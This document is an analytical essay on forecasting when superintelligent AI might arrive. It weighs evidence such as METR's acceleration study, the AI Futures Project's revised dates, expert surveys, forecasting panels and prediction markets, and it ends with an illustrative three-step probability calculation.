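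Staff surveys suggest a much larger effect. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. If their labour had become 12 times as effective, Tadepalli's formula would imply progress nearly four times as fast (12^0.55 ≈ 3.9), twice what METR found. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. In its own wider survey (METR, 2026), METR's staff reported smaller gains than any other group, perhaps because they knew from earlier research that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

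Code output is a somewhat better measure. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents must have at least doubled what each researcher achieves, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. He presents this as his own opinion and says that some colleagues disagree. METR's result is also consistent with each researcher's productivity having more than doubled. In Tadepalli's formula, researchers have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace if research computing stays the same.

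METR's study does not resolve Naam's doubts about real work, and Faisal's later article shows that Naam still holds them. Naam's figures came from OpenAI and Google, so a study of Anthropic does not test them directly, and METR's estimate covers only the kind of task that he thinks exaggerates progress. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast on clear tasks and more slowly on vague ones, which include tasks that require research taste.

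The evidence as a whole suggests that by October 2026 AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.3 to 2. Even at the upper figure, one year would bring only as much progress as two years without AI, and it is uncertain how long the speedup would last.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates have changed

The AI Futures Project published its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earned a reputation with a 2021 essay forecasting the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, whose author also helped with the new scenario, describes that essay as mostly accurate. Since publishing the scenario, the project has moved its dates both earlier and later.

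| Published | Automated coding or research | Superintelligence or TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI passes human level in mid-2027 | Superintelligence by early 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI that codes almost autonomously in May 2031 | Superintelligence in July 2034 |
| April and August 2026 | Earlier dates than in December; before November, Eli Lifland's median for SAR was about 2030 | Earlier dates than in December |
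| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 |

The first row is a scenario rather than a central estimate. When Kokotajlo announced the December revision, he said the team's estimates were already later than 2027 in April, according to tportal's *AI bi mogao biti 'posljednja tehnologija koju će čovječanstvo izgraditi'*. His new estimate was around 2030. Isshiki (一色), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, says the model's forecasts shifted by about four years. The older version relied heavily on software that improves itself, while the new one included shortages of electricity and chips and delays in building data centres.

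Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, said at the time that many others had also pushed their dates back as they realised how uneven AI's performance was. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) also quotes him warning that real-world inertia would delay complete social change.

The November forecasts reversed the revision. Mowshowitz reports that METR's study influenced them most, and that the team now thinks AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance that progress would speed up in the ways it did. All the new dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

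A forecaster who sees an event she had given a 4% chance should change her forecast a lot, so moving a date is not a fault in itself. The changes also count against a simple bias, because these dates moved later and then earlier, whereas Musk's date for AI smarter than any human has only moved later since 2024.

But consistent probabilities should not swing too much. Suppose a forecaster first gives an event probability *p* and revises it until the event happens or the deadline passes. If her probabilities are consistent, the squared changes should on average add up to p(1 − p). Suppose she puts the chance of SAR by the end of 2027 at 35%, lowers it to 10% and then raises it to 50%. (These figures are invented but roughly in keeping with the dates in the table.) Her squared changes already add up to 0.25² + 0.40² ≈ 0.22, close to the average of 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23 for the whole period up to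 the deadline, and at 50% she is still as uncertain as possible. One such path could be bad luck, but another reversal would be hard to put down to luck.

The dates are unstable partly because progress in the model feeds on itself, so a small change in an assumption can move them by years. In the earlier table, lowering *r* from 1.2 to 0.8 lengthened ten doublings from 19 months to six years, and we can't tell from the existing evidence which value is right. The width of the project's range is therefore more informative than its central dates. At least anyone can soon check the latest forecasts. If TED-AI has not arrived by the start of 2028, a 35% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.12 and a 65% forecast will get 0.42.

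### Christiano's one in three

Christiano told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November that he thinks there is "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year on the current path if developers do not slow down, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. By superintelligence, he means AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. Patel summarized this as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government.

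He said he had changed his mind because of AI's recent performance in mathematics and computer science and METR's recent finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled despite diminishing returns and limited computing power. In a lecture in Toronto he also cited a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. The share of these jobs that AI did acceptably rose from less than 2% to about 40% in a year, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

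In the same lecture, he said that he had raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on data he had little confidence in. If superintelligence within a year requires such acceleration, his one-in-three estimate for superintelligence within a year implies about a 50% chance even with it (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3). He therefore thinks the loop will probably keep speeding up but is unsure whether a year is long enough.

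Christiano's views have changed a great deal. Patel's 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, gives Christiano's odds for extremely powerful AI as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In September 2026 he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%, and by November he considered it closer to 10%. He says his most obvious mistake over the years was to expect slower progress. He may have corrected that mistake or overcorrected it, and one forecast is not enough to tell which.

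His forecast is not obviously a sales pitch, because he wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until security and safety methods catch up, which would cost OpenAI money. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) also make clear in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that he speaks only for himself. But he runs an AI safety nonprofit, and alarm helps such organisations raise money. Infobae quotes Gizmodo's view that it would be cynical to stop at that explanation.

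Mowshowitz is at least as worried about superintelligence but more cautious about the date. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He warns against treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

He also thinks people are reacting too strongly to METR. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of acceleration for months, so an outsider who believed them should have learned little when METR confirmed it. Others had more reason to be surprised. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The AI Futures Project and Christiano both relied on METR's study, so their agreement is not independent evidence. If METR misread the data, all of these dates are too early.

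### If human-level AI came in 2029

In the other reading of Musk's forecast, AI surpasses humanity a year after reaching human level. To judge that reading, we have to assume that human-level AI arrives in 2029 and ask how likely superintelligence is by the end of 2030.

Metaculus asks forecasters how many months will pass between the first general AI and the first superintelligence. The answer depends on which system counts as the first general AI. A system could pass the four tests for "weakly general AI" and still be useless as a researcher, so the feedback loop would not have begun. An AI that matches skilled people at nearly everything, including AI research, would be much closer to superintelligence.

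The AI Futures Project's forecasts imply very different intervals between milestones. In *AI 2027*, going from human level to superintelligence takes about eight months. In the December 2025 model, the typical dates for autonomous coding and superintelligence are just over three years apart. By November 2026, the team thought it quite possible that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would both arrive within 2027.

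GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra are three and a half years apart. If the distance from human-level AI to superintelligence is about as large, covering it in one year would require AI to progress at an average of 3.5 times the historical rate. At the doubled pace that METR found, it would take 21 months. Davidson and Houlden estimated a probability of about 60% that, after AI had fully automated AI research, better software would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would compress more than ten. Nobody knows how many years of progress separate human-level AI from superintelligence, so 40%, midway between these two figures, is a sensible starting estimate of the chance of getting there within a year.

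#### Experiments and physical work

Davidson and Houlden's estimates assume full automation, but an AI could match skilled people at most tasks and still need human help to choose research directions. That would lower the 40%. The timing partly offsets this, because an AI that arrives in the middle of 2029 leaves 18 months until the end of 2030.

A year is long enough to train several generations of models, since Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training within about four months of each other. Chips are a harder limit than training time, because companies take years to build chip factories and power stations. The hardware available in 2030 will depend mostly on decisions made before human-level AI exists.

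Superintelligence as defined here requires no physical skill, so slow progress in robotics would not delay it. The need for physical experiments could still delay it in fields such as medicine. An AI cannot become better than the best specialists at predicting a drug's effects without data that only a laboratory or a clinical trial can provide.

#### Deliberate pauses

Governments or companies might also decide to stop. Dario Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Jensen Huang and President Donald Trump disagreed. METR was at Anthropic during those same weeks and found that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI later published figures on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training and proposed that the industry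 use this measure to agree on a pace. Companies would need such a measure to verify an agreement, but the measure alone would not slow development.

Christiano thinks people will quite likely need to slow the process, and he worries that they would find it hard. If a company built a dangerous model and then stopped, a foreign state could steal the model and continue, and the company would be under pressure to start again. But human-level AI would be far more alarming than anything that existed in September 2026, so support for a pause could grow quickly.

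A short pause would lower the probability only modestly. Suppose superintelligence would otherwise arrive in the 18 months from mid-2029 to the end of 2030, with every month equally likely. A six-month pause would delay it past the end of 2030 in a third of cases. If such a pause has a 50% chance of happening, the probability of superintelligence by that date falls by a sixth, from 40% to about 33%. Longer pauses and a shortage of computing power would lower it a little more.

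That leaves a roughly 30% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 if human-level AI comes in 2029. Someone who expects *r* to be well above 1 could defend 60%, and someone who thinks experiments will limit the pace of progress could defend 10%. The chance of AI that surpasses all of humanity combined is much lower. Under the criteria used here, the AI has a year to solve open problems in ten fields, so that year would have to begin by the start of 2030, within months of human-level AI arriving.

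## What surveys, forecasting panels and prediction platforms say

The 30% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 applies only if human-level AI arrives in 2029. Thousands of AI researchers, several hundred recruited forecasters and many volunteers have estimated when something like human-level AI will exist. The forecasts below all predate November 2026, so they don't reflect METR's study of Anthropic or the Riemann proof.

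### AI Impacts' survey of researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts writes in the group's *FAQ* that she surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the latest survey, her group wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). They answered in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026.

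The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone adopts it, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Some respondents name the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, while others estimate the chance that it happens by given years. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

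A second question is when machines will be able to do all occupations. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms that the wording has barely changed between rounds, so changes in the forecast dates mostly reflect changes in opinion or in who answered.

| Survey round | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
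| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The date for all tasks moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the last two rounds, a slip rate of about −4. Musk's date for AI smarter than any human moved later over roughly the same period.

#### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but the surveyed researchers put it 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the team that ran the survey does not know why the gap is so large.

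The order of the questions may explain part of the difference. Before respondents give a date for all occupations, they estimate dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may remind them how much those jobs involve. "Every task" is more abstract, and people can easily think of tasks that computers already do. AI Impacts also gives each respondent only a random selection of the questions, so a person may never see both versions and notice the conflict.

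Even specialists can confuse the definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap from the 2023 round. But it describes the question with the earlier date as being about AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much lower standard than the one AI Impacts used. This wording makes the gap look like the time between reaching an easy goal and a hard one, when the two goals AI Impacts asked about are nearly the same.

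A survey's median date should not be quoted alone. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the probability curve and combining forecasts about tasks with forecasts about occupations. For an earlier survey round, this method gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103.

The early end of the curve matters most for 2029. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 round, the chance reached 10% by 2027 for all tasks, but only by 2037 for all occupations. So researchers asked about tasks gave a little over a 10% chance by 2029, while those asked about occupations gave well under 10%.

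#### Who is missing from the survey

Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its sample. Like their employers, these staff have inside knowledge and a financial interest in early dates, so including more of them would probably make the forecast dates earlier but not necessarily more accurate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people who choose to work on AI tend to be optimistic about it, which may also bias the results.

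### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same people repeatedly over three years. Its panel, LEAP, includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. The institute compares these experts with superforecasters, who have excellent records on ordinary forecasting questions, and with members of the public. It usually reports each group's median answer.

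In the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how likely it is that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they expect this to happen if it does. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 80% and 2050.

People often quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI, but it is a conditional median. It leaves out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100. The probability of agreed AGI by 2050 is about

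0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40, or 40%.

The experts also gave a 25% conditional chance by 2039 and a 75% conditional chance by 2065. In the same way, these become about 20% and 60%. The year by which the experts think agreed AGI is as likely as not therefore falls between 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047. (Multiplying medians is only approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.)

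The institute did not ask about 2029. If the 20% chance by 2039 were spread evenly, at about 1.6% a year, the chance by the end of 2029 would be about 6%. The actual figure may be lower, because most people who expect AGI in the late 2030s think it is less likely to arrive in the next few years than in later ones.

The AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It must also be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. A footnote in the same report sets a still higher standard, describing the milestone as beating "the top human performance" on most non-physical work. It is unclear which version panelists had in mind.

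#### Forecasting what other panelists will think

The AGI question is also about agreement among panelists, who may need time to recognise AGI or may never agree about it. The institute had trouble with a similar question in the panel's first round. That question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match at the end of that year. The institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios.

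*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, sets out why it was wrong to treat these answers as probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose one panelist is sure that progress will fall halfway between moderate and rapid, and that the panel will split evenly between the two. She answers 50% for each, though she has no doubt about what will happen. Another panelist thinks clearly moderate and clearly rapid progress are equally likely, and that everyone will recognise whichever occurs. He also answers 50% for each, but only his answer is the probability of each scenario. Comments on *Introducing LEAP*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, record that the institute corrected its report after readers raised the problem.

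The choice of scenarios can also affect answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario described something close to AGI by 2030, so someone who expected much less had no suitable option.

The newer AGI question avoids titotal's problem because it asks for the probability that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. But this is still a forecast of opinion, and the probability that AGI exists by a given year should be somewhat higher.

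### Metaculus and prediction markets

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus without staking money. The site combines the forecasts into a median that gives more weight to recent ones. On 26 July 2026, its list of AGI questions showed a median of 23 August 2028 for "weakly general AI", from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", from about 1,900.

The four-year difference reflects the harder tests in the second question. Neither question requires AI to beat the best specialists. The site's forecasters are volunteers with an interest in AI, and their median forecasts could shift by years before the conditions are close to being met.

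One Metaculus question provides some evidence of how well forecasters predict AI progress. Since 2021, the site has asked when an AI program will be better than people at making Metaculus forecasts. In December 2024, the median was August 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2026 to February 2040. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the site's seasonal tournament, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One tournament may not satisfy the question's conditions. If it does, the event came almost four years before the median but within the middle half of the distribution, so judging the forecast by its median alone would greatly overstate the error.

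Prediction markets, where people buy and sell contracts on an outcome, have an additional problem when the outcome is several years away. Suppose a contract pays $1 if superintelligence exists by the end of 2029, and the market pays no interest on deposits. A sceptic who thinks the chance is zero can bet against it, but her money is tied up for three years. If she could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the bet is worthwhile only if the contract costs more than about 11 cents. A price of 11 cents could therefore mean an 11% chance or almost none. Traders may also expect arguments over whether an AI counts as superintelligent, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists resolution criteria among the persistent annoyances of prediction markets.

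### The few questions about superintelligence

Most surveys ask only about AGI because it is easier to define than superintelligence. Respondents can compare an AI with a profession they know, and people could judge the result. An AGI forecast sets an upper limit on the chance of superintelligence by the same date, so the experts' forecast of roughly 6% for agreed AGI by 2029 would imply less than 6% for agreed superintelligence.

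*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes an early survey from 2012 and 2013. Respondents gave an even chance of AI that could do most human professions by about 2040 to 2050, and expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive within two years of such AI.

Metaculus forecasters expected a shorter wait. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a question by casens, asks for the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. In November 2024, the median of 283 forecasters was 42 months, and the middle half of the distribution ran from 12 months to almost 12 years. Forecasters gave about an 11% chance of a wait longer than 50 years.

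We can combine these two Metaculus questions, though the answers are 20 months apart. If weakly general AI arrived in August 2028, 16 months would remain until the end of 2029. The forecasters gave a 25% chance of superintelligence within 12 months of that, so the chance within 16 would be a little higher. This is close to the earlier 30% estimate, but the agreement is weak evidence because "weakly general AI" is a far lower starting point. Forecasters who expected it to arrive early may also have expected a longer wait afterwards.

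Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI and superintelligence. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% thought AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. For superintelligence, which the survey defined as AI far better than the best experts in a wide range of fields, 6% thought it already existed and 21% expected it in six to ten years. Slightly more than half thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough.

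The sample is small, and these percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If 6% of researchers believe that superintelligence exists, that doesn't mean there is a 6% chance that it does. Still, the same people gave clearly different answers for AGI and superintelligence, so an AGI date is a poor substitute for a superintelligence date.

### Todd's scorecard

The 80,000 Hours review *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five groups of forecasters and found that all of them had moved their dates earlier and that none seemed especially reliable. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, later compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months and concluded that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress (Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 24 October 2026).

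| Question | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most panelists | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above the average of every group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
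| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment by now | Most forecasters: no large effects | No large effects |

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. He also reports that three of his own five formal forecasts were within the range he had given and two were much too low. His median forecast for the companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may turn out to be too high.

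Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025, forecasters could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so many, including him, chose numbers between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. A model whose score rises from 2% to 4% has roughly doubled its odds of solving a problem. At the same rate, a score of 10% would next rise to about 20%, but many people would guess 12%.

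#### Checking the time-horizon forecasts

The panel's report supports Todd's account of the time horizons, with a few corrections. He writes that most people expected 3 hours by the end of the year and that AI reached this in April. Three hours was the public's median forecast, and METR did not add the relevant model, Claude Mythos Preview, to its chart until 8 May. The Forecasting Research Institute reports 3 hours and 6 minutes for the model, which is slightly below the experts' and superforecasters' median forecasts and below the 4 hours that Naam gives.

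The forecasts still look slow, because panelists made them when the year was a third over. The best horizon at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. To reach the 3.4 hours the experts forecast for the end of December, the horizon would have had to double about every seven months, METR's original trend from 2019. Doubling every four months would have given over 6 hours, which is what Todd predicted.

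The experts' forecast for longer tasks was slower still. Their median date for an 80% horizon of 8 hours was 2030, while even the seven-month trend would put it in autumn 2027. Superforecasters gave 2028 and the public 2037. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on both horizon questions, so Todd's ranking of the two groups may already be out of date.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

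#### Problems like the Millennium Prize Problems

The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 asked researchers when AI would solve an unsolved maths problem, "like a Millennium problem" in Todd's words. Their median answer was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance of it happening by December 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

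The 2026 results meet the condition as Todd words it, because he gives a Millennium problem only as an example. OpenAI's October manuscripts contain solutions to hundreds of open problems, many with proofs that software had checked. A stricter reader might require AI to solve one of the prize problems without help. The Riemann proof has passed extensive checks, but a human guided the work. OpenAI's agents found their Navier–Stokes solution themselves, but Todd notes that formal validation could take years. AI may therefore have met the stricter condition in September 2026, but this is not settled. Few of the researchers who expected to wait until the 2050s would have predicted such a dispute in 2026.

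The Forecasting Research Institute's experts look much better on a similar question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The Riemann proof clearly qualifies as a case where AI substantially helped. If the judges accept it, a 60% forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16, which is respectable. The question had a long deadline and allowed human help, so the experts could be nearly right without expecting anything like the events of 2026.

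#### Company leaders

Todd finds that company leaders were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, though not by much. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. He also rates the *AI 2027* scenario as one of the most accurate forecasts, because events have moved at 70 to 90% of its pace. The scenario underestimated revenue, forecasting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

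This record is better than Musk's missed deadlines would suggest, but Todd's rule of thumb comes from short forecasts. Applied to Musk's all-humans claim, it could stretch almost six years to more than 17, putting the date anywhere between 2029 and 2041. Todd's evidence does not show whether the rule holds for such long periods, or for a level of ability that nobody has reached.

### How much the scorecard shows

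Todd has a stake in the finding that almost everyone's forecasts were too slow. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing company hype. The finding supports his earlier position, and he now writes a newsletter about AGI. He is open about his own misses, which makes deliberate bias less likely, but he still chose which forecasts to discuss.

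The date of the review matters more, because he scored the forecasts in October 2026, although several were for the end of the year. A forecast of 32% on a benchmark proves too low as soon as a model scores 40%, but it cannot be shown to be too high until the deadline. Anyone who scores forecasts before they are due will therefore find mostly underestimates. The failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected had the opposite problem, because only forecasts that were too early could fail before AI arrived. The FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts missed by so much that they will still be wrong in December. The revenue and time-horizon forecasts also missed, but by less.

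The questions are also few and closely related. The same faster trend drove the scores on both benchmarks and METR's horizons, and it probably helped revenue. Someone who misjudged that trend in 2025 would have got all four wrong, so these errors are better counted as one or two mistakes than as four. A forecaster who corrected the mistake, as Todd says he did by the end of 2025, may no longer underestimate the pace of progress.

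#### From benchmarks to superintelligence

A forecaster who extrapolates trends well can correctly predict AI performance on FrontierMath, a math benchmark with a maximum score, and still have no idea how much more progress superintelligence would require.

The right correction to the panel's dates depends on which of its past forecasts AGI most resembles. Todd expected AI to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, about five years after his forecast, but AI nearly reached that score in just over one year. If the experts' AGI forecast were too slow by the same factor, the wait from 2026 would be about five years instead of 24, and the conditional median would move from 2050 to 2031. But most forecasters were right about GDP and employment, and if AGI is more like those, the 2050 median needs no correction.

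The panel's definition partly resembles a benchmark, because it requires performance and does not depend on companies adopting the AI. But it also has a cost limit and covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including many whose tasks are hard to test. A partial correction therefore seems justified, but 2031 would still be a date for AGI rather than superintelligence.

Slow adoption by firms explains part of the small effect on the economy, but forecasters who thought about ordinary work may also have understood something the benchmarks do not measure. Anyone who uses the scorecard to argue for earlier dates should also consider this successful forecast.

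#### How much weight superforecasters deserve

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about politics, economics and world events. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Those questions usually have precedents, and the answers come soon enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. Superintelligence has no precedent, and no forecast of its arrival has yet been scored as correct.

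Superforecasters have a weaker record on AI. In a tournament that closed in October 2022, they gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and about 20% by 2050. Experts gave 3% by 2030 and 46% by 2050. The panel's 2026 figures imply about 40% by 2047 for superforecasters. The questions differ, but superforecasters have moved much closer to the experts' earlier estimate.

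Superforecasters have also been more sceptical than AI forecasting experts about sudden acceleration. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study about the chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. The median AI forecasting expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. That would be three times the old rate of progress, and METR has since estimated that one company was progressing at twice the old rate. The superforecasters could still be right, but their 8% now seems more likely to be too low.

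Good forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, and between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 about twice as much as AI experts did, on the institute's ten-point scale. Their general skill is a reason to take them seriously, particularly as few of them profit from early dates, but not to rank them above AI experts on this question. Equal weight seems fair, and the choice of weights makes little difference because the two groups' AGI dates are now only three years apart.

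AI systems may soon be the obvious alternative to human forecasters. An analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute in July 2026 suggested that they had matched superforecasters on a changing set of questions. But Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody yet knows how well this ability carries over to less conventional questions. When the institute tested AI forecasters about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A forecast of superintelligence is harder to check than either kind, so an AI's answer deserves no extra weight for now.

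## Working out a calibrated probability

Most published forecasts are about AGI, so to get a probability for superintelligence you have to combine other estimates. The first step is to define superintelligence, because changing the definition can change the probability more than new evidence does. The question here is whether, by 31 December 2029, there will be an AI that could pass the any-human test, which requires beating leading specialists on at least 180 of 200 secret tasks in 20 fields. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) defines superintelligence similarly, as "much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks".

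### Three steps to superintelligence by 2029

The most discussed route to superintelligence by 2029 has three steps:

1. Automation: AI takes over AI research by the end of 2028.
2. Breadth: the resulting AI surpasses the best people at essentially all cognitive tasks by the end of 2029, if nothing holds development back.
3. No delay: no pause or shortage pushes this past the end of 2029.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a usable threshold for the automation step, called the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). A company has a SAR when it would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI.

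The table multiplies three sets of inputs. Each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened.

| Inputs | Automation | Breadth | No delay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 4% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 19% |
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 58% |

All nine inputs are illustrations. They represent positions that people hold, but none of the people named below has endorsed these numbers.

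Thomas Kwa's simple model, which METR published in February 2026, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research in about 2032. A central date of 2032 leaves some chance of an earlier arrival, which is 15% by the end of 2028 in the sceptical set. Marcus would go lower. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he ruled out AGI during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. The sceptical figure for breadth reflects data Naam collected from OpenAI and Google, in which AI does much worse on messy everyday work than on benchmarks.

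The middle figure for automation is the forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made in August 2026, when he was the most bullish member of his team. Mowshowitz would now be surprised to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028, so his figure is probably above 0.5. For breadth, the middle set follows the blogger Scott Alexander, who writes in *My AI Opinions* that nobody knows how fast recursive self-improvement will go, and that it could fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". He also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, which is one reason to put the chance of no delay at only 0.75.

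Lifland and his colleagues, who hold the fast position, think a SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027. If "likely" means 65%, and the chance is the same in 2028 if none arrives in 2027, the probability by the end of 2028 is 1 − 0.35² ≈ 88%. They also give a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work (TED-AI) before 2028. Taking the midpoint, 50% ÷ 65% ≈ 77%, so they think TED-AI would usually follow a SAR within the same year. By their reasoning, 80% by the end of 2029 is cautious. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects much the same result a little later. He predicts AIs "at least as good as the best human experts in every field" by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

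The chance of no delay depends partly on politics. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put forward a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November Representative Yassamin Ansari called for an urgent pause, and that Geoffrey Hinton had warned that Congress had "maybe a year" to act. Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang oppose a slowdown. The chance of no delay is higher in the fast set than in the middle one because an AI otherwise due in early 2028 could arrive a year late and still meet the deadline. By the same reasoning, the sceptical set's 0.9 is too high, since a late arrival leaves no room for delay, but lowering it to 0.7 would change the product only from 4% to 3%.

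Most of the disagreement comes from the automation step. Between the sceptical and fast sets, the automation figure rises sixfold, the breadth figure rises by a factor of 2.7 and the figure for no delay barely changes. With the other inputs held at their middle values, moving automation from 0.15 to 0.9 raises the result from 6% to 34%, and moving breadth from 0.3 to 0.8 raises it from 11% to 30%.

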